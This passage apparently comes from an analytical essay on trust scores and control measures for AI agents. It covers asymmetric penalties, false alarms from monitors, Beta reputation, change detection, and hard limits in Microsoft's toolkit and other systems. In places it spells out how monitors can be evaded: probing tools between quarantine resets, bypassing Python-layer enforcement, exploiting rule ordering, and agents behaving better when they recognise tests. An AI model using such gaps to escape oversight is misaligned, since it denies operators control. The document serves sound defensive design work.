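The description of m is inconsistent. The rule requires m to be above 1, but the simulations use 0.001 and 0.01. Dividing by 0.01 would multiply a bad seller's reputation by a hundred. Presumably the simulations cut reputation by 0.1% or 1% for each defect. If so, with a 1% penalty, a seller with one defect in 10,000 chips should score about 0.63 after a million sales, close to the 0.6 that Thottungal Valapu and colleagues report.

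The same calculation shows that the seller's score would fall over time even if its quality didn't change. The seller's reputation levels off once its gains and penalties balance, but the defect-free reputation it is compared with keeps growing. After ten million sales, the score would be about 0.1. The paper recommends choosing m so that a typical defect rate barely lowers the score, but this works only up to a certain number of sales.

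Their test of sellers that turn bad later is more encouraging. These sellers had a defect rate of 0.1% for 500,000 transactions and then 0.15% or 0.2%. Their scores eventually roughly matched those of sellers that had been bad from the start, so the early good behaviour gave them no lasting advantage. But this is very gradual misconduct, unlike a sudden leak.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), which scores agents on the reports they make about one another, also considers escalating penalties. With these, the number of valid reports an agent needs to make up for its false ones grows with the square of the number of false ones. If an agent keeps making false reports at a steady rate, its reputation declines indefinitely, but this would also happen to an honest reporter that makes occasional mistakes.

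### What an honest agent pays

The cost to honest agents is easy to calculate for the simple rule. Suppose an agent never misbehaves, but the monitor wrongly flags it with probability ε (epsilon) in each round. It gains a(1 − T) with probability 1 − ε and loses bT with probability ε. Its score settles, on average, where the two balance:

a(1 − ε)(1 − T) = εbT

Solving for T gives the resting score:

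T = a(1 − ε) / (a(1 − ε) + bε)

With a = 0.05, b = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, this is 0.0475/0.0725, or about 0.66. The agent has done nothing wrong, but its score looks like that of an agent that misbehaves in a third of its rounds. Only the ratio of b to a matters, so reducing both by the same factor doesn't help.

| Rounds wrongly flagged | b = a | b = 3a | b = 10a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
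| 2% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.47 |

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for a score in which old evidence fades, like *DynaTrust*'s. An agent that passes 90% of its checks, with each failure counting three times as much as a pass, has a resting score of 0.75, as in the table. In the paper's simulation, scores settled within 0.007 of the predicted values on average.

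Nipu and colleagues treat the low resting score as a safety feature, because a real drop in reliability produces a much larger drop in trust. Their controller combines five such scores, and in the simulation it withdrew a risky permission an average of 3.1 steps after an agent's factual reliability collapsed. Yet a single score with their settings would take about 14 steps to fall from 0.75 to their threshold of 0.55. The combined score was probably close to the threshold before the collapse, so part of the speed came from giving reliable agents little room for error.

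Without fading, the totals in *DynaTrust* lead to the same long-run resting score, with Ψ in place of b/a. The system wrongly flagged 2.2% of ordinary tasks. If it flagged an honest agent's interactions at the same rate, a Ψ of 10 would give a resting score of 0.82. With a Ψ above about 104, the score would be below 0.3, and the system would eventually isolate every honest agent. The effect on honest agents therefore depends heavily on Ψ, whose value is missing.

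Resting scores also don't show how much an individual agent's score moves. With a = 0.05, b = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, an honest agent spends only about 30% of its rounds above a threshold of 0.8, assuming it keeps working whatever its score. If only agents above the threshold get work, as in many of these systems, the first false flag could exclude an honest agent permanently, because any false flag lowers its score to 0.5 or less and it gets no further rounds to recover.

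The score also becomes very sensitive to the monitor. If an operator installs a new judging model that wrongly flags 5% of rounds, up from 1%, honest agents' scores fall by 0.04 under a symmetric rule and by 0.25 when b is ten times a. Someone reading the scores might conclude that all the agents had got worse at once.

Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms from current agent safety monitors were about safe behaviour. This share can be very different from ε, the share of honest rounds that the monitor flags. If 10 rounds in 1,000 contain a violation, and the monitor catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 990 (about ten), more than half of its alarms are false. A monitor can therefore be quite accurate and still produce mostly false alarms, each of which halves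 an honest agent's score.

A heavy penalty also makes it easier for rivals to harm an agent. Anyone who can provoke one flag against an agent can cut its score from 0.95 to 0.475, and the agent then needs 19 honest rounds to reach 0.8. A symmetric rule with the same speed of recovery would lower the score only to 0.90.

### Making the penalty safer

An operator could accept the lower scores and lower the threshold to match. If the monitor flags honest agents in 5% of rounds and hijacked ones in 20%, their resting scores are 0.66 and 0.29 under the rule with b = 10a. They are 0.95 and 0.80 under symmetric smoothing at λ = 0.9, which has a roughly similar memory. The gap is much wider under the asymmetric rule, but the scores also fluctuate much more. The gap is about twice the typical standard deviation under both rules, so the asymmetric rule is hardly better at telling the two kinds of agent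 apart. Its advantage is its strong reaction to the first violation.

Defenders of asymmetric rules can also grade the penalty by severity. Suppose a minor violation cut the score by 5% and a serious one by 50%. If only one false flag in ten is for a serious violation, the honest agent's resting score rises from 0.66 to 0.91. If half of them are, it rises only to 0.78. So grading helps if most false flags are for minor violations, but Yan and colleagues found that false and genuine alarms often had similar risk scores. A monitor that mistakes a harmless action for a leak may well rate it as serious. As with limits on single readings, it would be safer to reserve the heavy penalty for events the system can verify.

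The system could also adjust the penalty to the agent's standing. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) considers AI agents that sell goods and finds that a flat penalty large enough to deter liars also harms honest sellers, who still receive some false complaints. It proposes a penalty that adapts to reputation, because buyers are less likely to detect a lie from a highly rated seller. This improves deterrence, but penalizing highly rated sellers more heavily would also make false complaints hurt them the most.

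Appeals would help more if somebody could decide them accurately. If reviewers overturned four out of five false flags and restored the lost score, ε would effectively fall from 5% to 1%, and the resting score would rise to 0.91. Yan and colleagues tested how well software could find the 239 false alarms in a set of 510. A small language model judged every case again, and of the 104 alarms it rated most likely to be false, 50 were, about as many as random picking would find. The researchers' own method found 65 in its top 104, so an operator who automatically granted those 104 appeals would also have cleared 39 agents that had behaved unsafely. Larger models may do better, but for now it seems sensible to use such rankings to decide which appeals a person reads first, as the researchers intend.

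Requiring confirmation before a large penalty looks much more promising. *AECG* (2026), which scores agents' skills instead of the agents, counts a failure against a skill only if two language models both attribute it to that skill and their average confidence is high enough. Otherwise the failure stays unresolved and changes nothing.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a similar two-step check, which decides whether to block a coding agent's actions but keeps no trust score. A quick first filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. When a slower second check reviewed everything the filter had flagged, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. The miss rates are rough because the test set included only 52 real dangerous actions.

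That trade is uncomfortable for blocking actions, because every miss lets a dangerous action go ahead, but it is excellent for a trust score. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.5, cutting false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% raises an honest agent's resting score from 0.52 to 0.96. The extra misses reduce the average penalty for a dangerous action by only about 11%, which the operator could offset with a slightly larger b. An operator could use the quick filter to block actions and wait for the second check before lowering the score. A false alarm would then only block one action. Anthropic's system works in a similar way. After a denial, the agent tries another approach, and the system calls in a human only after three denials in a row or 20 in total.

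Having a second judge confirm each violation corrects the monitor's mistakes, but it can't help an agent that someone has tricked into a real violation. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues have an authority review every report of a defective chip before any seller loses reputation, and they record rejected reports so that others can identify buyers who often raise false alarms. They leave open the case of a buyer who damages a good chip and then reports it. The authority would find that the chip is defective. Similarly, if an agent leaked a file after reading a rival's planted instruction, the second judge would confirm the leak. To protect the agent's score, the judge would also have to find out who caused the violation.

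## The case for counting evidence and stating uncertainty

An agent that did four of its first five jobs properly has the same average, 0.8, as one that did 4,000 out of 5,000 properly. The first could easily turn out to be excellent or dreadful, while the second has a long enough record to show fairly clearly how it behaves. On this view, a system should keep both an estimate of each agent's conduct and a measure of how much evidence the estimate rests on.

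Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed what is probably the best-known way to do this, with online marketplaces in mind. Their system counts an agent's good outcomes, r, and its bad ones, s. It starts by treating every possible rate of good conduct between 0 and 1 as equally likely. As outcomes come in, the likely rates bunch together into a curve that statisticians call a beta distribution. The mean of the curve is the agent's score:

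mean = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The width of the curve shows how uncertain the score is. If m is the mean, the standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)/(r + s + 3)). Four good jobs out of five give a mean of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.16. With 4,000 out of 5,000, the mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is under 0.006. The extra 1 and 2 in the formula for the mean have the same effect as adding one good job and one bad job to the agent's record, so they pull the mean towards 0.5 when the record is short and hardly change it when the record is long.

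The counts don't have to be whole numbers. A round with a signal of 0.95 adds 0.95 to r and 0.05 to s. Jøsang and Ismail also let a valuable transaction count for more than a trivial one. Negative signals don't fit this scheme, though. The simplest fix is to treat a leak's signal of −0.1 as 0, but then leaking one address counts the same as leaking a whole database unless the operator gives the second a larger weight.

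### Why forgetting leads back to smoothing

Agents change, so Jøsang and Ismail multiply both counts by a forgetting factor before adding each new outcome. With λ as the factor and x as the signal, the update is:

r ← λr + x

s ← λs + (1 − x)

In one example, an agent has 25 good outcomes followed by 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, its score falls to 0.5 only after the last bad outcome. With a forgetting factor of λ = 0.9, the score falls below 0.5 after seven bad outcomes.

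This update turns out to be exponential smoothing in disguise. Let n be the total count, r + s. Adding the two lines above gives n ← λn + 1, so the total climbs from 0 towards 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 for λ = 0.9 and 100 for λ = 0.99. Once it gets there, it stays there. Now let m be the share of good outcomes, r/n. Since n no longer changes, and 1/n equals 1 − λ, dividing the first line by n gives:

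m ← λm + (1 − λ)x

In the long run, counting evidence and smoothing produce the same score, but counting also measures how uncertain that score is. *MiniRep* (2026), a system for debates between agents, smooths with λ = 0.85, so its scores rest on the equivalent of about 6.7 rounds of evidence.

The identity holds for r/n, but the Beta score also includes the two imaginary jobs, whose weight never decays. At λ = 0.9 the settled score is (10m + 1)/12, so even a perfect agent can't score above 11/12, or about 0.92. Agents keep the same ranking, but an operator who switches from smoothing to Beta scores and keeps a threshold of 0.95 will exclude every agent.

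Forgetting also undermines the reason for counting evidence. At λ = 0.9, an agent has 4.1 rounds' worth of evidence after five rounds and 10 after five thousand, so a thousand times the experience counts as only about two and a half times the evidence. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009) prove in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* that any fixed forgetting factor caps certainty in this way.

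ElSalamouny and colleagues also worked out when forgetting improves predictions. Their agent moves at random between four hidden states, in which it succeeds 100%, 70%, 30% or 0% of the time. When the agent changed state in more than half of the rounds, forgetting made predictions worse, and the best estimate was a plain average of all the evidence. When it stayed in each state for a while, forgetting helped, but only with a well-chosen forgetting factor, and for very stable agents the error was extremely sensitive to that choice. When the agent never changed, it was again best to forget nothing. They conclude that forgetting makes sense only when changes are fairly rare, and they would rather model the hidden states directly. That seems right in principle, but it requires estimating how often each agent changes and what it changes into, and a new agent has little history to estimate from.

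### A newcomer's first ten rounds

The two methods differ most at the start. The table follows a new agent that works honestly, with a signal of 0.95 in every round and λ = 0.9. The smoothed score needs a starting value, so the table shows two.

| Rounds worked | Smoothed, starting at 0 | Smoothed, starting at 0.5 | Beta score | Standard deviation of the Beta score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
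| 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.12 |

The Beta score reaches 0.8 after five rounds. The smoothed score takes 11 rounds if it starts at 0.5 and 18 if it starts at 0. Smoothing gives every new signal a weight of 0.1, even when the old score is only a guess. In the Beta score, the starting guess counts only as much as evidence from two jobs, so new evidence soon outweighs it.

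This works in both directions. If the newcomer leaks a file in its second round and the system counts the leak as 0, the newcomer's Beta score falls from 0.65 to 0.48. The same leak takes a veteran from 0.88 to 0.80. The newcomer loses about twice as much for the same act because the system has much less evidence that the leak was out of character, though the difference may look unfair.

Keeping the uncertainty separate also lets an operator be as cautious as the job requires. For harmless work, the operator could use the mean alone. For work with customer records, the operator might subtract two standard deviations from it. After ten rounds, the newcomer in the table would have a mean of 0.84, or 0.61 after the subtraction. At λ = 0.9, however, this agent's lower figure never rises above 0.69, no matter how long it works. An operator this cautious needs a λ closer to 1, so that the score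 keeps old evidence for longer.

### Letting the record set its own weight

Wang and colleagues, whose method adjusts the smoothing factor to each agent, also start from counts of good and bad outcomes, but they measure certainty differently. They use a curve showing how likely each possible rate of good outcomes is. The curve starts as a flat line, and certainty is half the area between that line and the current curve. One bad outcome gives a certainty of 0.25, and a hundred give 0.99. Mixed results lower the certainty, so ten good outcomes give a higher certainty than five good and five bad.

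To set the weight on the past, they treat the agent's record as if it were an adviser, and count a prediction with an accuracy of 0.95 as 0.95 of a success for it. The adviser's success rate then becomes the weight. (The printed algorithm appears to have this backwards, since it raises the weight when predictions are wrong, so implementers should follow the description in the text.)

Suppose an agent's record predicts 90% good outcomes. A batch of 50 jobs with 45 good ones gives the record an accuracy of 0.95, while a batch with only ten good ones gives it 0.31. If every batch counts with full certainty, the weight on the past is about 0.95 after ten batches of the first kind, and the first batch of the second kind lowers it only to 0.89. So the method reacts slowly when a reliable agent first turns bad.

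Wang and colleagues tested the new method on six kinds of simulated provider. When a provider gave good service 90% of the time, the method predicted its behavior better than any fixed discount did. For a scam artist that turned bad halfway through, the new method and a fixed discount that gave old evidence little weight both did well, but the new method's certainty also dropped sharply at the turn, which could serve as a warning. When a provider switched between good and bad every two steps, every method had an error of around 0.5, no better than always guessing 0.5.

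They also tested the new method on the ratings of five real Amazon sellers, with 60 to 452 ratings each. Its average error was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for the best fixed discount, which gave the past a weight of 0.82. A difference of 0.01 across five sellers is hardly evidence of better predictions, and both errors are large. But the best fixed discount could only be chosen in hindsight. The new method needed no tuning, which is an advantage for an operator with many different agents and no time to study each one.

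### A correction that treats the unknown as bad

SGTO-MAS handles short records with a much simpler device. It multiplies the smoothed score T by a factor that grows with the number of interactions, n:

corrected T = T(1 − e^(−n/ς))

The constant ς (a form of the Greek letter sigma) sets how quickly the correction shrinks. After ς rounds, an agent's corrected score is 63% of its uncorrected score, and after 3ς rounds it is 95%. Jamshidi doesn't give ς a value. If ς is 10, an agent with an uncorrected score of 0.8 has a corrected score of 0.31 after five rounds and 0.8 after five thousand.

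This correction distinguishes a newcomer from a veteran, and it is easy to add to an existing smoothed score. But the result is still one number, so a promising agent with only five rounds of history looks the same as a veteran that deserves its 0.31. An operator would want to give the newcomer more work and the veteran less. A brand-new agent gets a corrected score of 0, whatever its starting score, so it looks as bad as the worst agent in the system.

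It is also unclear how much the correction matters in SGTO-MAS, because the formulas for choosing agents and weighing their answers use the uncorrected score. Jamshidi's tests held a separate confidence indicator at 0.5 in every run, so they can't show whether the system's confidence is related to its accuracy.

Another weakness is that n never falls, so an idle agent keeps its full score. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) lets evidence fade with a half-life of three days and reports the Beta score together with the amount of evidence left. An agent with a fresh, spotless record worth 20 jobs scores 0.95, which falls to 0.78 after nine idle days, with only 2.5 jobs' worth of evidence left. This is more accurate than either keeping the score or simply cutting it, because the agent has become unknown rather than bad. But bad records fade too, so an agent with 20 bad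 jobs rises from 0.05 to 0.22 over the same nine idle days.

### How a newcomer gets its first job

If new agents start with a low score, they may never get the work that could raise it, however well the score is calculated. But if they start with a higher score than a disgraced agent has, the disgraced agent gains by coming back under a new name.

Sporas, an early reputation system, settled this by starting newcomers at the minimum score so that nobody would gain by changing identity (*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, 2026). This also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. Jøsang and Ismail set the problem aside by assuming that nobody can change identity. That assumption may be reasonable within one company's system, but not on an open market.

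Stating the uncertainty helps somewhat, because it distinguishes an unknown agent with a score of 0.5 from one with a long, mediocre record and the same score. The system can then give the unknown agent a chance and refuse the other. But it still has to decide what kind of chance to give, since some unknown agents will be past offenders under new identities.

One option is probation, in which a newcomer does real but low-stakes work with few permissions, as in the bottom tier of Microsoft's toolkit. Probation costs little and gets useful work done, but evidence builds up slowly. Starting from the flat curve, ten clean rounds still leave a 31% chance that the agent breaks the rules more than a tenth of the time. An operator who wants to be 95% sure that the agent breaks them less than 1% of the time needs about 300 clean rounds in a row. Low-stakes work also deserves less weight. If each small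 job counts for a tenth of a normal one, an agent with a perfect record and no forgetting needs 30 jobs instead of three to reach a Beta score of 0.8.

Even these figures hold only if every job is a separate piece of evidence. Looking up the same order 30 times doesn't show much more than looking it up once. For this reason, the connected-vehicle system in *A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems* (Müller, Meuser and colleagues, 2019) gives less credit for repeated successes among the same group of agents.

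Supervised trial tasks are faster than probation. In the early days of online shopping, Consumer Reports had its own staff make test purchases, which Jøsang and Ismail describe as an exception, because other rating systems did little for new merchants. An operator can test an AI agent in the same way by planting a malicious instruction in a document, using fake customer records, and seeing what the agent does, hundreds of times in parallel. Probation might never produce such a situation, and in a test nobody gets hurt if the agent fails. The tests cost money to write and run, and an agent that recognises them can behave better than it will at work. Mixing them in with real jobs would make them harder to recognise.

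The third way for a newcomer to get started is through a sponsor, an established agent or company that vouches for it. In the method of Wang and colleagues, a client multiplies its belief in the sponsor by the sponsor's belief in the newcomer. If those beliefs are 0.8 and 0.9, the client's belief in the newcomer is 0.72. The belief lost in the multiplication becomes uncertainty rather than distrust, which is more sensible than the SGTO-MAS correction.

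The client also lowers its trust in sponsors that turn out to be wrong. In one simulation with two referrers, one turned dishonest halfway through. The client's estimate of a provider fell from 0.90 to about 0.71, then recovered to 0.88 within about five steps. Its trust in the bad referrer dropped from 0.98 to 0.15 in about ten. This is encouraging, but the client had 50 dealings of its own with the provider at every step, so it could quickly check the referrers' claims. Someone deciding whether to hire an unknown agent has no such dealings to check against. A dishonest sponsor could also vouch for one new identity after another. Advogato, a trust measure that treats trust as a limited flow from a trusted starting point, bounds how many malicious identities can get in this way.

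For AI agents, trial tasks seem the best of these options, because tests are easy to repeat and how one copy performs is good evidence of how other copies with the same model and instructions will perform. Probation can then catch problems the tests missed. Sponsors are most useful when the client can't run tests itself, but only if the sponsor has something to lose.

### Testing for a change in conduct

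The hijacked agent from the previous section breaks a rule in 20% of rounds instead of 1%, and its smoothed score is around 0.8. At λ = 0.99, it would keep nearly any job with a threshold of 0.7, even though its conduct has obviously changed.

A cumulative-sum test, a standard tool in factory quality control, looks for the change itself. It adds the logarithms of the likelihood ratios already worked out for this agent (20 to 1 for a violation, and 1.24 to 1 the other way for a clean round) instead of multiplying the ratios. The running total starts at 0, rises by 3.0 with every violation and falls by 0.21 with every clean round. It can't go below 0, so a long clean record can't delay a later alarm. The test raises the alarm when the total reaches a set level.

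With the level at 4, one violation doesn't raise an alarm, but a second within ten rounds of the first does. This test catches the hijacked agent after about 11 rounds on average and gives a false alarm for an honest agent about once in 1,140 rounds. Raising the level to 7 reduces false alarms to about one in 18,000 rounds, but detection takes 17 rounds. By comparison, a smoothed score with λ = 0.99 and a threshold of 0.9 takes about 64 rounds to catch the hijacked agent.

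That comparison slightly overstates the test's advantage, because an operator could tune the smoothed score for the same purpose. With λ = 0.9 and an alarm limit of 0.866, the score sets off an alarm for an agent with a clean record after exactly the same pairs of violations as the test does. The test is clearly better when the score has a long memory or when, as with most trust scores, the threshold doesn't depend on how the agent normally behaves. It therefore makes sense to run a test alongside the score instead of using one number for both purposes.

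However, if four agents work on each query, one false alarm per 1,140 honest rounds means one about every 280 queries. If the monitor wrongly flags honest agents in 5% of rounds, not the 1% the operator assumed, the same test gives a false alarm every 69 rounds, or about every 17 queries, and people would soon start ignoring the alarms. The operator also has to decide in advance how large a change to look for. A test designed for a jump to 20% will be slow to detect a rise to 3%.

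A system can also compare an agent with its peers instead of with its own past. Müller and colleagues argue that reputation based on experience changes too slowly when a sensor breaks or an attacker takes over a vehicle. When vehicles send conflicting reports about the same stretch of road, their system groups the reports by similarity and checks each one against the largest group, so several agents with low trust can overrule one with an excellent reputation. This can expose a fault at the first false report, but it only works if several agents observe the same thing and most of them are honest. False accusations also harm honest agents, because the central broker suspends everyone involved in a dispute until it decides who was wrong.

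An alarm could also replace constant forgetting. The system would keep an agent's full record for as long as its conduct seemed stable, so that five thousand rounds would count for more than five. When the test raised an alarm, or the provider installed a new model, the system would set the old counts aside and treat the agent as a newcomer. If a false alarm erased those counts, an honest agent would have to find work again without a record. It would be safer to store the old counts while someone investigates the alarm, and restore them if nothing has changed.

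## The case for hard limits and deposits over an average

An agent can handle 9,999 orders properly and then delete the customer database. Its average score would still be excellent, and reporting the score's uncertainty wouldn't help, because the uncertainty would be tiny after so many orders. On the fourth view, no average of past conduct should be enough to earn an agent a dangerous permission. Fixed rules should determine what the agent may do, with the score used only as advice.

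A good record is even less useful when someone hijacks the agent, because the agent keeps the score it earned beforehand. Hijacking is a central worry for developers. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) starts from a list of risks that includes goal hijacking, tool misuse and identity abuse, published by OWASP, a software security organisation.

A system could apply this view by allowing an action only if a rule permits it, no rule forbids it, the possible loss is within a limit, and the score is high enough. The score can then only restrict the actions that the rules and the loss limit already allow.

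### How good conduct makes up for bad

Microsoft's toolkit shows why a score alone is risky. Its tutorial *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring* describes the calculation as it stood in April 2026. The toolkit scores each agent on five dimensions, smooths each score with λ = 0.9, and combines them into a total out of 1000. Policy compliance and security count for 25% each, output quality for 20%, and resource efficiency and collaboration with other agents for 15% each.

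If an agent fails every security check but is perfect in everything else, its security score falls towards 0 while the other four stay at their maximum. Its total settles at 750, which is within the "trusted" tier (700 to 899). If the agent started at 1000, the first failed check lowers its total by 25 points, and it leaves the top tier only after the fifth. The table shows where the total settles for this and other kinds of permanent failure, assuming a perfect record on the remaining dimensions.

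| What the agent always fails | Resting score | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Output quality | 800 | Trusted |
| Security | 750 | Trusted |
| Security and policy compliance | 500 | Standard |
| Security, policy compliance and output quality | 300 | Probationary |

The toolkit revokes an agent automatically when its score drops below 300. The last agent in the table breaks every rule and produces nothing of value, but it uses few resources and works well with other agents, so its score approaches 300 but never drops below it.

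The way the toolkit records tasks makes this worse. A successful task sends a perfect signal to both policy compliance and output quality, while a failed one lowers only output quality. Microsoft chose this because an agent can fail a task without breaking a rule. That is reasonable for failures, but an agent can also break a rule and succeed. If an agent violates policy once in every job but still completes it, each violation (counted as 0) comes with a success (counted as 1), so its compliance score hovers around half the maximum instead of falling to 0, and its total hovers around 875. An agent that fails half its tasks and has no other faults averages 900, the threshold for the top tier.

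The documentation has changed since April, but the problem remains. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification from May, keeps the five weights and the smoothing factor. It raises the minimum score for the standard tier from 400 to 500 and for the probationary tier from 200 to 300, but every agent in the table stays in the same tier. New agents start at 500, in the standard tier.

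The same draft includes flat deductions for serious events, which are applied outside the average. But the largest deduction is 100 points, so an agent with a perfect score can have a critical incident and still be in the top tier at 900. Each positive signal adds 5 points by default, so 20 of them offset the deduction.

### Triggers outside the score

Besides the score, the toolkit has a separate monitor that quarantines an agent if it makes more than 100 tool calls in a minute, fails 20 calls in a row, or asks ten times for something it has no permission to use. These triggers apply whatever the agent's score, which is what supporters of hard limits want.

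But they catch malfunctioning agents much better than dishonest ones. A single successful call resets the count of failures, so an agent can fail 19 calls out of every 20 indefinitely. Leaking a file normally counts as a successful call, because the tool did what the agent asked. The quarantine also ends automatically after 15 minutes, and Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), another draft specification, resets the counts of failures and refused requests to 0 on release. An agent probing for a badly protected tool could therefore make ten attempts every 15 minutes, or about 960 a day, unless somebody notices. A quarantine also doesn't affect the trust score unless developers connect the two themselves.

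Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* describes a stricter system that is hard to reconcile with the other documents. It has four dimensions instead of five, and a person has to reinstate a quarantined agent, which returns with a score of 300. Scores can rise by at most 50 points a day, so the agent needs at least eight days to get back to 700. Without the manual step, a quarantine would lower the total by only 125 points, because it takes 500 points off the behaviour dimension, which has a weight of 25%. An agent with a perfect score of 1,000 would then come out of quarantine at 875, still trusted.

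An operator can't tell from these documents which quarantine rule applies and would have to test the installed version. The difference between 15 minutes and a human decision is large enough to matter, even though some inconsistency is normal in unfinished software and the toolkit's Rust package, *agentmesh 4.0.0*, is still labeled "Public Preview".

### Permissions the score can't grant

The toolkit's best protection is its system of capabilities, which are permissions for particular actions, such as reading data or running a database query. Microsoft treats "Should I trust it?" and "What can it do?" as separate questions. It uses the score for the first, while the second depends on the agent's credentials, which cover only certain capabilities and expire after 15 minutes.

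In one example from Microsoft's coordination draft, an agent with a score of 800 asks to use a database tool. It passes the trust threshold of 700, but it has permission only to read data, so the system denies the request. A list of forbidden capabilities also overrides any permission the agent holds. The 750-point agent from the table would still count as trusted under these rules, but it could misuse only the tools somebody had explicitly given it.

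The same developers' April tutorial shows how easily a high score can exempt an agent from such rules. Its sample policy includes a rule that allows agents in the top tier "unconditionally". That rule has the highest priority, and the sample program stops at the first rule that matches, so it never checks these agents against the prohibitions below. The capability check might still stop an agent, but within this policy a high average is enough on its own. Putting the prohibitions first would fix this.

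Fixed rules can also fail silently. In the toolkit, if a rule refers to missing information, the system skips the rule. Microsoft calls this a safe default, and it is safe for a rule that allows an action, but skipping a rule that forbids an action leaves it open unless another check blocks it. Rules can also be bypassed. According to *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party summary, the toolkit enforces its rules in a layer of Python code and not in the operating system, so an agent that could run commands outside that layer would avoid them. The summary says the toolkit's documentation recommends running agents in separate containers.

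Other designs limit the score's influence from the start. In the *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), an informational draft that Hood submitted independently, an agent's tier depends on how a governance platform has verified and registered it. The behavioural score accompanies the agent's identity as extra information. Hood's company, Nomotic, uses a score in its own product, but Nomotic's *Dynamic Trust* lets the score shift the overall assessment of an action by only 10% in either direction by default. The score has more influence in borderline cases, which it can settle, and when it falls below 0.3, at which point the agent needs human approval for everything it does. Requiring approval is a sensible use of an average, because a mistake there wastes somebody's time but doesn't put a database at risk.

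### Capping the total

A designer can keep a single score and still stop good conduct from hiding a serious failure by capping the total. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) scores ten aspects of a finished task's full record from 0 to 100, then takes a weighted average. Security has a weight of only 8%, so an agent with a security score of 0 and perfect marks elsewhere would average 92. The system therefore caps the total at 30 if security, faithfulness to what the tools returned, or consistency of execution scores 29.9 or lower.

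Nag and colleagues tested five language models on nine tasks, and the cap held several scores at exactly 30. The scores themselves are less reliable, because the only judge was one of the five models being tested.

However, a cap makes the total jump at the threshold. With perfect marks elsewhere, an agent with a security score of 29.9 gets a total of 30, and one with a security score of 30 gets 94.4. The security score is also an average, of six kinds of attack, so good results against some can still offset failures against others. Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and poisoned memory have weights of 20% each, and the other four have 15% each. If an agent failed completely against both of those and two of the others, but got perfect marks on everything else, its security score would be exactly 30, which is enough to avoid the cap, and its total would be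 94.4.

The cap also leaves out one of the most heavily weighted aspects, whether the agent still follows the user's original instruction. A score near 0 on this aspect means that an injected instruction has taken over, yet the total would be 85 if the three capped aspects stayed perfect. In practice a successful injection would probably lower the security score as well, but a separate limit for each kind of failure would be safer. An operator of Microsoft's toolkit could set similar limits using its breakdown by dimension, for example by refusing sensitive work to any agent whose security score is below 85% of the maximum. With λ = 0.9, two failed checks in a row would take a perfect agent below that threshold.

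### Keeping a ledger of penalties

Another approach is to record only penalties, so that an agent can't build up credit through good behaviour. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, by Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026) of Ericsson, proposes this for mobile phone networks, where one company's agents use tools made by another. The score rates the tools rather than the agents. A tool starts at 100 and loses points for recommending settings too far from the approved ones, reaching parts of the network outside its scope, making performance worse, giving inconsistent recommendations, and other recent anomalies.

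score = 100 − (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₅p₅)

Each penalty p is between 0 and 100, and the weights w add up to 1. A tool with 10,000 clean calls loses as much for going outside its scope as a tool with ten. The penalty lasts until an operator acknowledges the violation or a set period ends.

But the ledger doesn't stop one dimension from compensating for another. Because the weights add up to 1, the formula is equivalent to a weighted average of the five values 100 − p. In Sharma and colleagues' example, going outside the permitted scope lowers the tool's score by 15 points, to 85. That is well above 70, where closer monitoring begins, so the tool keeps all its privileges.

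They do solve a problem in SGTO-MAS, where a single leak can add to three of the four risk terms. If one action triggers several penalties within 60 seconds on the same piece of equipment, only the largest counts. This is fairer, but it can also hide how serious an event was. In their main example, a tool loses 18 points for bad recommendations after a faulty update, 10 for worse performance and 3 for an anomaly. Its score falls to 69, which starts the monitoring. If the first two penalties had come from the same action within a minute, the score would have been 79 and the monitoring would not have started.

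Their fixed rules for what happens next protect the tool as much as the network. A trusted tool can't lose all its access at once. It first spends at least 24 hours by default in a monitored state, where it can still change settings, and then at least four hours in a restricted state, where it can only read. So if a tool's score falls from 80 to 20 in one event, the tool can go on changing the network for another day unless an operator changes the policy. A new tool still in its learning period, however, loses access immediately after a critical violation. Sharma and colleagues want to avoid cutting off a useful tool over a brief disturbance such as planned maintenance. The delay makes sense for gradual faults, but it also gives an attacker who takes over a trusted tool 24 hours to use it. A restricted or revoked tool needs an operator's approval to regain a higher level of access.

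### Deposits

Permissions limit what an agent can do, while a deposit makes its owner pay for what it does wrong. *Skillsets on the Chain*, by Gao and colleagues, combines a deposit with two thresholds and smooths its trust score in the same way as SGTO-MAS. Agents submit skills, such as trained models or scripts, for others to use. A checking agent tests each skill against its description, and the system rejects any skill that scores below an admission threshold. The test results also count toward the submitting agent's smoothed score. If that score falls below a second threshold, the system can blacklist the agent's cryptographic key or take computing credits from its deposit.

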